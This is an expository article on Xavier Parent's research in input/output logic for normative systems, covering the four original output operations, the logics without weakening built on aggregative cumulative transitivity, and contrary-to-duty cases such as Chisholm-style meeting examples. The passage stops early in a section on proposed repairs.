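# Xavier Parent's research on input/output logic for normative systems

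## How does input/output logic derive obligations from a code of norms?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It took shape as a field of symbolic logic in the early 1950s, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright treated obligation as analogous to necessity. A sentence is necessary if it holds in every possible world, meaning every complete way things might be, and obligatory if it holds in every ideal world. In the opening chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara trace this analogy back through Leibniz to fourteenth-century logicians. For conditional obligations, Bengt Hansson and David Lewis later replaced the ideal worlds with a ranking of worlds. In this approach, called preference-based, x is obligatory given a if x holds in the best of the worlds where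 a holds.

Input/output logic starts from an explicit list of conditional norms, such as a statute or a set of house rules. The logician David Makinson and the computer scientist Leendert van der Torre founded it. Their paper *Input/Output Logics* (2000) describes processes that resemble inference, except that the inputs need not be among the outputs. Conditional obligation was one of their leading examples.

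Xavier Parent, a French logician, came to this work from philosophy. He completed a doctorate on conditional obligation at the University of Aix-Marseille I in 2002, worked with van der Torre in Luxembourg from 2009 to 2019, and has been at TU Wien since 2021. In 2025 he obtained the habilitation, the French accreditation to supervise research, in computer science at Toulouse. His curriculum vitae (Parent 2026) lists publications with completeness theorems for both input/output systems and the rival preference-based systems.

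### Why start from norms rather than worlds?

Makinson and van der Torre's own reason was philosophical. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), they point out that people can respect a norm or break it, and can judge a legal norm by a moral one, but that it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. Yet deontic logicians routinely apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms, as if norms had truth values. In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen asked how there can be a logic of norms if they are neither true nor false, a problem now named after him. The way out is to distinguish a norm from the statement that, according to a particular code, someone ought to do something. "John ought to leave the room", taken as a report on the house rules, is true or false like any other report.

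A defender of possible worlds can answer that deontic formulas were always meant as reports of this kind. In a 1999 paper, Makinson set a stricter demand, which was to identify a code's implicit norms from its explicit ones without presupposing a deontic logic. A model of ideal worlds does not contain the code, so it cannot show which norm an obligation came from.

Parent and van der Torre also object to maximising in their own chapter of the Handbook. They argue that ranking worlds brings in an assumption from the theory of rational choice, that there is a well-defined order of better and worse and a normative judgement picks out the top of it. They contrast this with the "bounded rationality" of Herbert Simon, who held that people seldom know the relevant probabilities, can rarely evaluate every outcome precisely and have unreliable memories. A complete ranking also requires any two worlds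 to be comparable, which is hard to believe of a world with more liberty and a world with less poverty.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Simon wrote about how people decide, whereas the preference-based definition states when an obligation holds, which doesn't require anyone to survey the worlds. The definition also doesn't require every pair of worlds to be comparable. Parent's *Why be Afraid of Identity?* (2012) presents a version in which the ranking is only reflexive and transitive, so one world may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

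The remaining argument is one of economy. Parent and van der Torre want to assume only detachment, the step from "if a, then x is obligatory" and "a" to "x is obligatory". Following the philosopher Paul Boghossian, they hold that someone who sincerely asserts a conditional but refuses to take this step has not understood "if". Detachment is a modest assumption, but the original systems, by definition, assume a little more.

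### From input to output

A norm is an ordered pair (a, x) of formulas of propositional logic, read as "if a, then x is obligatory". The formula a is its body and x its head. Since the pair is not itself a formula, it cannot be negated or joined to another pair with "or", and it is not treated as true or false. An unconditional obligation is written (⊤, x), where ⊤ is a tautology. A code, or normative system, is a set N of norms. The input A is a set of formulas that describes the situation, and the output out(N, A) is the set of obligations that the code yields in that situation.

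In the course handout *Input/output logic*, Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015) warn students not to confuse (a, x) ∈ N, which means that the norm (a, x) belongs to the code N, with x ∈ out(N, a), which means that x is obligatory according to the code when a is the case. The purpose of the logic is to determine when the second statement holds.

Two more pieces of notation are necessary. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A in classical propositional logic. N(A) is the set of heads of those norms whose bodies are in A. The simplest of the four standard operations, "simple-minded output", is then:

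out1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

The formula works from the inside out. It first takes everything that follows from the input, then collects the heads of all norms whose bodies are in that set, and finally takes everything that follows from those heads. Suppose that N contains (a, x) and (a ∨ b, y), and that the input is a. Since a implies a ∨ b, both norms apply and the output is Cn(x, y). Without the inner Cn, the second norm would not apply. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic in this role to a "secretarial assistant" who prepares the inputs and unpacks the outputs, while the norms themselves turn one into the other.

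*"Sing and Dance!" Input/Output Logics without Weakening* (Parent and van der Torre, 2014) illustrates the limits of out1 with a legal example. Penal law may require that grand larceny go on the offender's criminal record, while administrative law requires a clean record for public office. Let l stand for "this person has committed larceny", r for "the larceny is on this person's record" and b for "this person stays out of public office". The code is N = {(l, r), (r, b)} and the input is l.

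Under out1, the consequences of l include l but not r, because committing larceny does not logically imply having a record of it. Only the penal norm applies, N(Cn(l)) is {r}, and the output is Cn(r). The larceny ought to go on the record, and there the matter stops. To reach the bar on public office, an obligation that has come out must be able to go back in. "Reusable output" allows this:

out3(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ N(B)}

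Here B ranges over the sets of formulas that contain the input, all their own logical consequences, and the head of every norm whose body they contain. The operation detaches from each such B and keeps what all the results have in common. In the example, every such B contains l, so it must contain r, the head of the penal norm, and because it contains r it must also contain b. The smallest such set is Cn(l, r, b), and each such set yields the heads r and b. The output is therefore Cn(r, b), and the person ought to stay out of public office.

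Audun Stolpe, in a doctoral thesis at Bergen in 2008, gave an equivalent definition that is closer to how one would calculate by hand. Begin with A0 = out1(N, A). At each later step, put what has come out so far together with the original input, apply out1 again, and add the result:

An+1 = Cn(An ∪ out1(N, An ∪ A))

For the larceny code, A0 is Cn(r), A1 is Cn(r, b), and nothing changes after that.

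The input does not include r, the fact that the larceny is on the record. Under out3 the person must still stay out of office because the larceny *ought* to be on the record, even if a clerk has forgotten to enter it. If the clerk had entered it, the input would be {l, r} and out1 would be enough to derive b. Deontic logicians call the step from a fact to a duty factual detachment, and the step from one duty to another deontic detachment. The operation out1 performs only factual detachment, while out3 performs both. Parent and van der Torre later revised how out3 chains duties because of cases where nobody fulfils the earlier duty.

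Disjunctive information requires a different fix. Suppose the code is {(l, r), (f, r)}, where f stands for fraud, and the court knows only that l ∨ f. Neither l nor f follows from this, so out1 yields only tautologies, even though an entry is due in either case.

"Basic output" goes through the possible completions of the input one at a time:

out2(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}

A set is complete if it is consistent and no other formula can be added without contradiction, or if it is the set of all formulas. Because the set of all formulas counts as complete, there is always at least one V, even when the input contradicts itself. Every complete set that contains l ∨ f contains l or f, so r is in the output for each V and therefore in the intersection of those outputs.

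The fourth operation, "basic reusable output", combines the two repairs:

out4(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ N(V), V complete}

If the code again includes the administrative norm (r, b) and the input is still l ∨ f, then out1 and out3 yield only tautologies, out2 yields r but not b, and out4 yields both.

### The rules and what completeness means

One can also describe the four operations through rules that lead from norms to norms. There are five:

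- Strengthening of the input (SI): from (a, x), infer (b, x), if b logically implies a.
- Weakening of the output (WO): from (a, x), infer (a, y), if x logically implies y.
- AND: two norms with the same body, (a, x) and (a, y), yield (a, x ∧ y).
- OR: two norms with the same head, (a, x) and (b, x), yield (a ∨ b, x).
- Cumulative transitivity (CT): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y).

| Operation | Name | Rules |
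|---|---|---|
| out1 | simple-minded | SI, WO, AND |
| out2 | basic | SI, WO, AND, OR |
| out3 | reusable | SI, WO, AND, CT |
| out4 | basic reusable | SI, WO, AND, OR, CT |

In the larceny case, SI turns (r, b) into (l ∧ r, b), and CT then combines this with (l, r) to give (l, b). Without CT, the rules cannot derive (l, b) from the code, which matches the result calculated with out1.

A proof system for input/output logic is sound if, whenever its rules derive (a, x) from N, the obligation x is in out(N, a). The ordinary definition of soundness, that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, does not apply because norms are neither true nor false. The system is complete if, whenever x is in out(N, a), its rules can derive (a, x) using only the pairs in N and the tautologous pair (⊤, ⊤) as starting points.

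The completeness proof for out1 starts with an output x and an input that triggers some norms. Among these are finitely many norms, (a1, x1) to (an, xn), such that the input implies each body and the heads together imply x. SI gives these norms a common body drawn from the input, AND joins their heads, and WO derives x from the joint head. Each rule corresponds to one part of the definition, and WO corresponds to the outer Cn. All four original operations include WO, so accepting any of them means accepting that every logical consequence of an obligation is also obligatory, a principle that many deontic logicians dispute.

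Makinson and van der Torre published the four operations, their rules and these theorems in 2000, nine years before Parent joined van der Torre in Luxembourg. They also related out2 to modal logic by translating each norm (a, x) into the modal formula a → □x, "if a, then necessarily x". Under this translation, x is in out2(N, A) exactly when x follows from the heads of the code taken together and □x is provable from the translated norms and the input in any of a range of modal systems. A similar theorem covers out4. The dispute over truth values is therefore much more about what the formulas mean and where the norms appear than about which inferences modal logic can reproduce.

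### Why the input need not come out again

If the input to the larceny code is l, the output is Cn(r) or Cn(r, b), depending on the operation. Neither contains l, which is correct, because the fact that someone has stolen does not imply that they ought to have stolen.

In preference-based logic, the best worlds where a holds are worlds where a holds, so "if a, then a is obligatory" comes out as a law, called the principle of identity. Makinson found this principle unacceptable, and avoiding it was one of his motives for input/output logic. The principle seems to directly violate Hume's maxim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Some logicians had tried to block it by requiring the condition to come earlier than the duty. Parent rejects this, as Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot had done, because many duties concern the same moment as their condition, such as "if there is a fence, it must be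 white".

Parent's view of identity is milder than Makinson's. In the 2012 paper, he defends Prakken and Sergot's argument that the principle is harmless in preference-based logic. In that logic, one can detach an unconditional duty from "if a, then x is obligatory" only if a is *settled*, meaning that no one can change it, and not merely true. Identity therefore implies at most that whatever is settled is obligatory. José Carmo and Andrew Jones objected that it must be possible to violate a genuine obligation. Parent replies that "ought" suggests this in conversation but does not logically imply it, just as "some" suggests "not all".

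This defence does not carry over to input/output logic, where a norm's body only has to follow from the input, with no condition about settledness. If identity held there, every fact in the input would become a duty. Parent can therefore tolerate identity in the other framework while leaving it out of input/output logic.

Makinson and van der Torre also studied systems that let the input through to the output, by allowing every pair (a, a) as a starting point in derivations. In the strongest case, out4, the system then reduces to classical logic, and the output is whatever follows from the input together with the norms, read as plain conditionals a → x. Suppose that the larceny is not on the record, so that the input is ¬r. The output then includes ¬l, an obligation not to have committed the larceny. Under all four original operations, the same input yields only tautologies.

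### What the Handbook chapter adds and leaves open

Parent and van der Torre's chapter gathers this material and corrects some misreadings of it. Critics had taken input/output logic for a mere proof system, an extension of classical logic, or a theory of obligation alone. Parent and van der Torre reply that the operations are a semantics in their own right, that other logics can replace Cn, and that the unconstrained operations are only one layer. A second layer reduces the code when its output would be inconsistent.

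They also discuss permission at length, again drawing largely on Makinson and van der Torre. An act is negatively permitted if the code yields no obligation to the contrary. Positive permission requires a separate list P of explicit permissions. Given a, x is positively permitted if (a, x) follows from the obligations together with at most one item of P. For example, if the code permits adults to vote, it permits unemployed adults to vote. Protective permission covers acts whose prohibition would stop people from using a permission they already have. The chapter's example, taken from Stolpe, is the Danish authorities' decision that freedom of expression covered the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* when it printed cartoons of Muhammad in 2005.

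In their chapter, Parent and van der Torre leave several questions open. They tentatively characterise an input/output logic as a definition of a normative system, a semantics for detachment, a proof system, and theorems connecting the semantics to the proof system. They do not know whether out4 has a step-by-step definition like Stolpe's for out3. Because codes tend to grow, they propose to study when two codes are equivalent and when a norm is redundant. They also propose to connect several codes in a network, so that the output of one becomes the input of another. For the layer with constraints, and for permission, they report partial characterisations by rules but no proof theory in the strict sense. On changing the base logic, they cite first results by Parent, Dov Gabbay and van der Torre, who proved completeness for input/output logics built on intuitionistic logic, which does not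 assume that every statement is either true or false.

The last item on their list was how hard it is to calculate an output and whether a machine can do it. Steen (2025) answers the second question in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*. He translates the task into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a propositional formula true, for which fast programs exist. His method covers eight output operations and sixteen set-ups with constraints. It also computes a finite representation of the whole output, so a user does not have to guess an obligation and test whether it follows.

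## Why give up weakening, and how should obligations be chained?

In two 2014 conference papers, Parent and van der Torre dropped weakening of the output (WO), the rule that the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory. They doubted the rule itself, and they wanted a new way of chaining obligations that WO would have undone.

### Singing, dancing and exercise

In *Sing and Dance!*, Parent and van der Torre argue against WO by retelling a story by the philosopher Lou Goble. Some performers give a party for Gene, who loves singing and dancing together but cannot tolerate either without the other. Every guest therefore ought to sing and dance. Fred chooses to dance without singing, and Gene throws a tantrum that ruins the party, which is a worse outcome than if Fred had done nothing.

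Suppose the code contains the single norm (⊤, s ∧ d), where s stands for "Fred sings" and d for "Fred dances". WO derives (⊤, d) from it, so if Fred dances without singing, he has fulfilled one of his obligations and is, in Goble's phrase, "not a complete scoundrel", though intuitively he has fulfilled none. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* (2024), give a medical example about permission. If one medicine is safe only in combination with another, a patient may take both, but it does not follow that the patient may take the first.

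A defender of WO could reply that Goble's story is about how to grade Fred, and that nobody has to give him credit for a derived obligation. Since the code is explicit, counting only the norms in N that he kept gives the right answer. But WO also causes a problem unrelated to grading, which Parent and van der Torre (2017) discuss in *Detachment in Normative Systems* and which goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose that a code makes both p and ¬p obligatory. From p, we can derive p ∨ q by WO. Together with ¬p this gives ¬p ∧ q, from which q follows by WO. Since q can be anything, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Forbidding the direct conjunction of p and ¬p does not help, because the derivation never conjoins them.

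The case against the old way of chaining comes from the philosopher John Broome. In his example, you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. With a for exercising and x for eating heartily, the code is {(⊤, a), (a, x)}. Cumulative transitivity (CT), the chaining rule of out3, derives (⊤, x), an unconditional obligation to eat heartily. On a conference poster, Parent and van der Torre object with Broome's question, "What, if you do not take exercise?" Strengthening of the input (SI) makes matters worse, since it turns (⊤, x) into (¬a, x), a duty to eat heartily for people who take no exercise.

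In *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (2014), Parent and van der Torre cite similar counterexamples going back to 1955, including one by Makinson. All rely on the intuition that the second duty lapses when someone violates the first. One could blame SI rather than CT, but Parent and van der Torre want to keep SI so that a duty does not vanish when someone violates it.

They don't want to give up chaining either, because it connects the parts of a code, as in the larceny case. Their rule, aggregative cumulative transitivity (ACT), keeps the earlier obligation attached to the later one: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, x ∧ y). In Broome's case it yields (⊤, a ∧ x), a duty to exercise hard and eat heartily, but no separate duty to eat heartily.

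In the larceny case, the input l now yields r, the duty to record the larceny, and r ∧ b, the joint duty to record it and stay out of office. The duty to stay out of office, b, follows on its own only once the larceny has been recorded. This is arguably closer to the administrative rule than the result of out3, since the rule requires a clean record, and the record is still clean until the larceny is entered.

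ACT and WO together bring CT back, as two steps show:

1. From (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), ACT gives (a, x ∧ y).
2. Since x ∧ y implies y, WO gives (a, y), which is the conclusion of CT.

Anyone who accepts ACT and rejects CT must therefore reject WO, whatever they think of the Fred example. To keep WO, one must either accept Broome's unwelcome conclusion or chain obligations in another way.

Parent and van der Torre write that the literature had overlooked this form of detachment. They mention one earlier logic that has it, which van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan published in 1998. That logic is preference-based, so keeping obligations together does not depend on an explicit code.

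### What Stolpe had already done

Audun Stolpe developed input/output logics without WO in 2008, as counterparts of out1 and out3. His chaining rule, mediated cumulative transitivity, lets one infer (a, y) from (a, x′) and (a ∧ x, y) if x′ logically implies x. An obligation can therefore trigger a norm through one of its logical consequences, even though the consequence is not itself obligatory.

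For example, suppose the party code also contains (d, h), which requires anyone who dances to wear soft shoes. The obligation s ∧ d implies d, so the norm about shoes applies and h is obligatory, although the code still yields no separate duty to dance.

However, Stolpe's rule does not help with Broome's case. If x′ and x are the same formula, the rule is CT. Conversely, SI turns (a ∧ x, y) into (a ∧ x′, y), and CT then gives Stolpe's conclusion. The two rules are therefore equivalent given SI, as Parent and van der Torre point out. Stolpe's logic avoids the duty to dance but still derives the duty to eat heartily.

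Parent and van der Torre replace Stolpe's chaining rule with ACT, which can also use the logical consequences of an obligation. In the shoes example, ACT yields (⊤, s ∧ d ∧ h). They also add reasoning by cases, which Stolpe's two logics do not cover.

### Three operations without weakening

Without the outermost Cn, the new operations allow only formulas that are equivalent to a conjunction of heads. For the simplest one, x is in O1(N, A) if and only if there is a finite set of norms M ⊆ N such that:

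- M(Cn(A)) is not empty, and
- x is logically equivalent to the conjunction of all the formulas in M(Cn(A)).

To compute an output, one picks some norms from the code, keeps those that the input triggers, and joins their heads with "and". From (⊤, s ∧ d) this gives s ∧ d and its equivalents, but neither s nor d. If the code contained the two norms (⊤, s) and (⊤, d), the output would include s, d and s ∧ d. Under out1 the two codes have the same output. Whoever writes a code can therefore use O1 to distinguish a package from two separate duties.

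It also keeps conflicting obligations from generating unrelated ones. If the code is {(⊤, p), (⊤, ¬p)}, the output is only p, ¬p and p ∧ ¬p, up to logical equivalence.

If the input triggers no norm, O1 yields nothing, whereas out1 and Stolpe's version yield the tautologies. Parent and van der Torre agree with von Wright, who held that an obligation to do something tautologous is not a genuine prescription.

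The operation for reasoning by cases follows the pattern of out2, with O1 applied to each complete set:

O2(N, A) = ⋂{O1(N, V) : A ⊆ V, V complete}

The operation for chaining is more complicated. A formula x is in O3(N, A) if and only if there is a finite M ⊆ N such that:

- M(Cn(A)) is not empty, and
- for every B with A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ M(B), x is logically equivalent to the conjunction of M(B).

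The sets B are defined as for out3, except that they must contain the heads triggered by the chosen norms M rather than by the whole code. Parent and van der Torre call such an M a *witness* for x. Because M(Cn(A)) must not be empty, the input itself has to trigger at least one norm in the witness. The other norms may depend on obligations already derived.

If M is a witness for x, then x must be equivalent to the conjunction of all the heads in M, because the set of all formulas always counts as one of the sets B and triggers every norm in M.

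Broome's code, N = {(⊤, a), (a, x)}, has three non-empty subsets. With the input ⊤, they give the following results:

| M | Smallest B | M(B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(⊤, a)} | Cn(a) | {a} | a is in the output |
| {(a, x)} | Cn(∅) | ∅ | the input triggers no norm |
| {(⊤, a), (a, x)} | Cn(a, x) | {a, x} | a ∧ x is in the output |

A witness for x alone would need heads whose conjunction is equivalent to x. Only {(a, x)} meets this condition, and the input ⊤ does not trigger its norm. So a and a ∧ x are obligatory, but x by itself is not. If the input is a, meaning that you do exercise, then {(a, x)} is a witness and x is obligatory by itself.

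### The rules and why they suffice

WO gives way to a much weaker rule, equivalence (EQ): from (a, x), infer (a, y), if x and y are logically equivalent. The three systems are then:

| Operation | Original counterpart | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | out1 | SI, EQ, AND |
| O2 | out2 | SI, EQ, AND, OR |
| O3 | out3 | SI, EQ, ACT |

O3 does not need AND as a separate rule. Given (a, x) and (a, y), SI turns (a, y) into (a ∧ x, y), and ACT then combines this with (a, x) to give (a, x ∧ y).

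Parent and van der Torre prove that each set of rules derives exactly the obligations in the corresponding output. The completeness proof for O1 is the same as for out1, except that the last step, from the joint head to x, uses EQ instead of WO.

For O2, suppose that x is in the output for a consistent input a but that the rules cannot derive (a, x). Adding formulas to {a} one by one, and skipping any that would make x derivable, gives a set V that is as large as possible without making x derivable. For every formula y, V must contain y or ¬y. Otherwise x would be derivable both from V with y and from V with ¬y, so the OR rule would make it derivable from V alone. One can also show that V is consistent, so V is complete. But x is not derivable from V, so by the completeness of O1 it is not in O1(N, V). Hence it is not in O2(N, a), which contradicts the assumption.

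The proof for O3 shows why witnesses must not contain spare norms. Let M be a witness for x given a, and let B be everything that follows from a together with all the obligations derivable from M and a by the rules. This B meets the conditions in the definition, so x is equivalent to the conjunction of M(B). By the completeness of O1, x is therefore derivable from a together with some of those obligations, a1 to an. ACT removes these obligations from the input but keeps them in the conclusion, which gives (a, a1 ∧ … ∧ an ∧ x). Since x is equivalent to the conjunction of all the heads of M, which already implies a1 to an, the extra conjuncts are redundant and EQ removes them.

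### Getting the old outputs back

How much do the new operations leave out? For O1 and O3, the answer is only the logical consequences. Closing their outputs under Cn gives the original ones exactly:

- out1(N, A) = Cn(O1(N, A))
- out3(N, A) = Cn(O3(N, A))

In Broome's case, for example, Cn adds x to a ∧ x. Complying with everything in the output therefore requires the same thing under O3 and out3, but the two differ in which parts count as obligations in their own right.

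The same equation fails for O2. Parent and van der Torre's counterexample is the code N = {(a, x), (b, x ∧ y)} with the input a ∨ b. Every complete set that contains a ∨ b contains a or b. The original operation out2 yields Cn(x) if the set contains a but not b, and Cn(x ∧ y) if it contains b. Both include x, so x is in out2(N, {a ∨ b}). O1 yields only x if the set contains a but not b, and only x ∧ y if it contains b but not a. These formulas are not equivalent, so the two cases have no output in common and O2 yields nothing. Its closure under Cn therefore contains only tautologies.

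This is a serious weakness in a logic meant for reasoning by cases. Suppose that larceny requires an entry on the record, that fraud requires an entry and a fine, and that the court knows only that the person committed one or the other. An entry is due either way, but O2 does not yield a duty to make one. O2 derives an obligation from the separate cases only when each case has some combination of heads that is logically equivalent to one from every other case.

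Parent and van der Torre left finding a better O2 to future research. Olszewski and colleagues later introduced a more general rule for reasoning by cases: from (a, x) and (b, y), infer (a ∨ b, x ∨ y). The rule is part of a logic that also checks for consistency. Applied to the counterexample, it gives (a ∨ b, x ∨ (x ∧ y)). The head is equivalent to x, so EQ yields the missing obligation, (a ∨ b, x).

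But the generalised rule also restores some weakening. Suppose the party code, (⊤, s ∧ d), also contains (b, d), which requires people at a ballet class to dance. The rule gives (⊤ ∨ b, (s ∧ d) ∨ d), which is equivalent to (⊤, d). Fred now has a separate duty to dance at Gene's party because of a norm about ballet classes, so Goble's objection applies again.

Parent and van der Torre also left open whether a single logic without WO could combine reasoning by cases with ACT. Olszewski and colleagues list such a system among those that logicians have since studied.

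### What an agent can no longer derive

Without WO, an obligation to do x does not follow from an obligation to do x ∧ y. That is right for Fred, but not in every case. Parent and van der Torre give the example of a norm that Smith should drive on the right side of the street and not kill Jones. It would be odd to deny that Smith should therefore not kill Jones. The remedy is to write two norms, but this makes the output depend on how the code is phrased. Under O1, a legislator who puts two independent duties into one sentence creates a single duty that one can only fulfil as a whole.

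WO is also useful for combining obligations. From "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother", one would like to conclude "honour your father". O1 yields only the conjunction "honour your father and do not honour your mother". This makes little difference to someone who means to comply fully, since satisfying the conjunction includes honouring their father. It matters more to someone who can do only part of what the code requires, because they can no longer tell from the output whether that part is worth doing.

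Giving up weakening also affects negative permission, the absence of an obligation to the contrary. Suppose the only norm is (⊤, s), meaning that everyone ought to sing. Dancing without singing, ¬s ∧ d, is forbidden only if the output contains its negation, s ∨ ¬d. O1 leaves this formula out because it follows from s but is not equivalent to it. Dancing without singing therefore counts as permitted, even though it violates the only norm. Olszewski and colleagues describe a code of this form, in which an explicitly permitted act conflicts with an obligation and yet also counts as negatively permitted.

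The equation out1(N, A) = Cn(O1(N, A)) suggests a way around this problem, which is to use O1 to list someone's duties and out1 to check whether an act is compatible with fulfilling them. WO then no longer determines what is obligatory, but the consequences it used to add can still be used to test plans.

### Obligations as sets

In *Cumulative Aggregation* (2016), Ambrossio, Parent and van der Torre restated the idea without propositional logic. They used "abstract normative systems", a framework that van der Torre and others introduced in 2012. The basic items can be anything, with no "and", "or" or logical consequence among them. A norm leads from a finite set A of conditions to a finite set X of things that are obligatory together.

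They compare two ways of combining "X if A" with "Y if B":

- Simple aggregation gives "X ∪ Y if A ∪ B".
- Cumulative aggregation gives "X ∪ Y if A ∪ (B \ X)".

B \ X is the set of conditions in B that are not in X. Cumulative aggregation thus drops any condition of the second norm that fulfilling the first obligation would meet. When B is A ∪ X, the rule is the set version of ACT.

In Broome's example, the norms are "{a} if {}" and "{x} if {a}". When the input is empty, simple aggregation yields only {a}, because it applies the second norm only when a (exercise) is in the input. Cumulative aggregation yields {a} and {a, x}, but not {x}.

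Goble's party example becomes a wedding with two possible codes. The first has separate norms requiring guests to dance (d) on Sundays and to sing (s) in spring. On a Sunday in spring, it yields the obligations {d}, {s} and {s, d}. If nobody sings, the guests have violated {s} and {s, d}, but {d} still requires them to dance. The second code has a single norm requiring both on a Sunday in spring, so it yields only {s, d}. If nobody sings, this code gives no reason to dance.

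Ambrossio and colleagues prove that simple aggregation yields exactly the unions of the requirements of finitely many norms whose conditions are all in the input. For cumulative aggregation, a chain of other norms may supply the conditions instead. The usual proof by induction on derivation length doesn't work here, because a derivation from the input {a} may pass through a step that depends on a condition outside the input. They also show that when each norm has one condition and one required item, and the items are propositional formulas, O1 contains everything simple aggregation yields and O3 contains everything cumulative aggregation yields.

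These results make ACT independent of classical logic, but they don't show that ACT is the right form of transitivity, a question Ambrossio and colleagues expressly set aside.

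## What should the logic say once a norm has been broken?

Many codes of norms provide for their own violation. Deontic logicians call an obligation contrary-to-duty if it applies because someone has violated another one, and since a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm they have struggled to formalise such obligations without contradiction. Parent and van der Torre try out O3, their chaining operation without weakening, on an example with the same structure as Chisholm's. Sven Ove Hansson, who credits it to Pörn, describes a man who ought to attend a meeting on 5 August. If he is going to be absent, he ought to send a note on 2 August to explain his absence. If he is going to attend, he ought not to send one. With m for attending and s for sending the note, the code is:

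N = {(⊤, m), (m, ¬s), (¬m, s)}

Suppose the man stays away, so the input is ¬m. Under out3, everything then becomes obligatory. The norm (⊤, m) applies in every situation, so each set B in the definition of out3 contains both m and ¬m. Only the set of all formulas meets this condition, and it triggers all three norms. Their heads include s and ¬s, from which every formula follows. out1, which does not chain norms, yields only Cn(m, s), but this includes a joint duty to attend the meeting and to explain one's absence from it.

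### Setting norms aside

Makinson and van der Torre responded in 2001 with constrained output, which borrows a technique from the logic of belief change. It removes just enough norms from the code to make the output consistent with the situation. The definition has three parts:

- conf(N, A) is the set of all N′ ⊆ N such that out(N′, A) ∪ A is consistent.
- maxfamily(N, A) contains the members of conf(N, A) that are not part of a larger member.
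- outfamily(N, A) is the set of outputs out(N′, A) for all N′ in maxfamily(N, A).

If outfamily has several members, one can take their intersection (the sceptical option) or their union (the credulous option).

With out3 as the underlying operation, any part of the code that contains (⊤, m) yields m, which contradicts the input ¬m. The largest part without it is {(m, ¬s), (¬m, s)}, and only its second norm applies. The outfamily therefore has one member, Cn(s), and the man ought to send the note.

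This is good advice if his absence is certain. In the course handout *Constrained I/O logics*, Parent and van der Torre (2015) take the input to be unalterably true, so the agent can only make the best of it. But the output no longer contains the duty to attend, so it doesn't show that the man has done something wrong. Staying away even counts as negatively permitted, because the output contains no obligation to the contrary. Marek Sergot suggested the name "drowning" for this problem.

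Drowning can also remove a duty that the man may still be fulfilling. Suppose we know only that he has sent the note, so the input is s. Two parts of the code are as large as possible without contradicting s: {(⊤, m), (¬m, s)}, which yields Cn(m), and {(m, ¬s), (¬m, s)}, which yields only tautologies. The sceptical option leaves no real duty, so sending a note of absence frees the man from the duty to attend.

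### What O3 keeps

O3 removes nothing from the code. An obligation is in its output if some set M of norms is a witness for it, and five subsets of N are witnesses when the input is ¬m:

| Witness M | Obligation |
|---|---|
| {(⊤, m)} | m |
| {(¬m, s)} | s |
| {(⊤, m), (m, ¬s)} | m ∧ ¬s |
| {(⊤, m), (¬m, s)} | m ∧ s |
| N | m ∧ ¬s ∧ s, a contradiction |

The other two non-empty subsets fail. The input doesn't trigger the norm in {(m, ¬s)}. A witness must give equivalent results for every B, but {(m, ¬s), (¬m, s)} yields s for the smallest B and a contradiction when B is the set of all formulas.

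So the duty to attend still holds, along with the duty to send the note. The output also contains a contradiction, but without WO only equivalent contradictions follow from it.

Parent and van der Torre defend including m ∧ ¬s in the output. Hansson imagines the man on 2 August, when he can still attend but does not intend to, reasoning, "I ought to change my mind, forbear note-writing, and attend the meeting." O3 supports this reasoning and constrained output does not. Which advice is better depends on whether the man can still attend, which the input ¬m does not specify.

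If he can't, the output still has to be sorted. Parent and van der Torre divide it into violations, whose negations follow from the input, and the remaining obligations, which they call cues for action. Here s is the only cue. Someone who wants to know what to do next therefore gets the same answer as from constrained output, along with a list of violations, but that list is too long.

### Two faults in the chaining rule

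At the end of the paper, Parent and van der Torre report two faults in ACT, their rule for chaining obligations. One is the pragmatic oddity, which Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot introduced in 1996. There ought to be no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. With d for the dog and w for the sign, the code is {(⊤, ¬d), (d, w)}, and the derivation runs:

1. SI turns (⊤, ¬d) into (d, ¬d).
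2. SI turns (d, w) into (d ∧ ¬d, w).
3. ACT combines them into (d, ¬d ∧ w).

A dog owner thus has a duty to have no dog and to put up a sign warning of the dog. The obligation m ∧ s in the meeting example arises in the same way.

The other fault is the irrelevant obligation, which Audun Stolpe had noticed in his own chaining rule. Add to the meeting code a norm (f, e), which requires people to leave the building if there is a fire:

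1. SI turns (⊤, m) into (¬m, m).
2. SI turns (f, e) into (¬m ∧ m, e), because a contradiction implies f.
3. ACT combines them into (¬m, m ∧ e).

It follows that the absent man ought to attend the meeting and leave the building, although there is no fire. Stolpe's remedy was to use plain transitivity, the rule that (a, y) follows from (a, x) and (x, y). Parent and van der Torre reject this rule because it again yields the unconditional duty to eat heartily in Broome's example.

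They hold that a logic should always block the irrelevant obligation, but they are less sure that it should always block the pragmatic oddity. People who fail to pay a tax usually have to pay both the tax and a fine, and a joint duty to pay both makes sense. The taxpayer can still do both, but the dog owner cannot usefully warn visitors about a dog that is gone.

Both derivations lead to an obligation that contradicts the input, so they add to the violations and never to the cues for action. They are still a problem, because under a logic meant to assess conduct correctly, the absent man should not count as having failed to evacuate. One argument for giving up WO was similar, since under WO Fred counts as having fulfilled an obligation when he danced without singing.

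### Three repairs

Parent and van der Torre suggest three solutions. The simplest is to allow ACT only when its result is consistent with the input, though in 2014 they did not yet have a semantics for the restricted rule.

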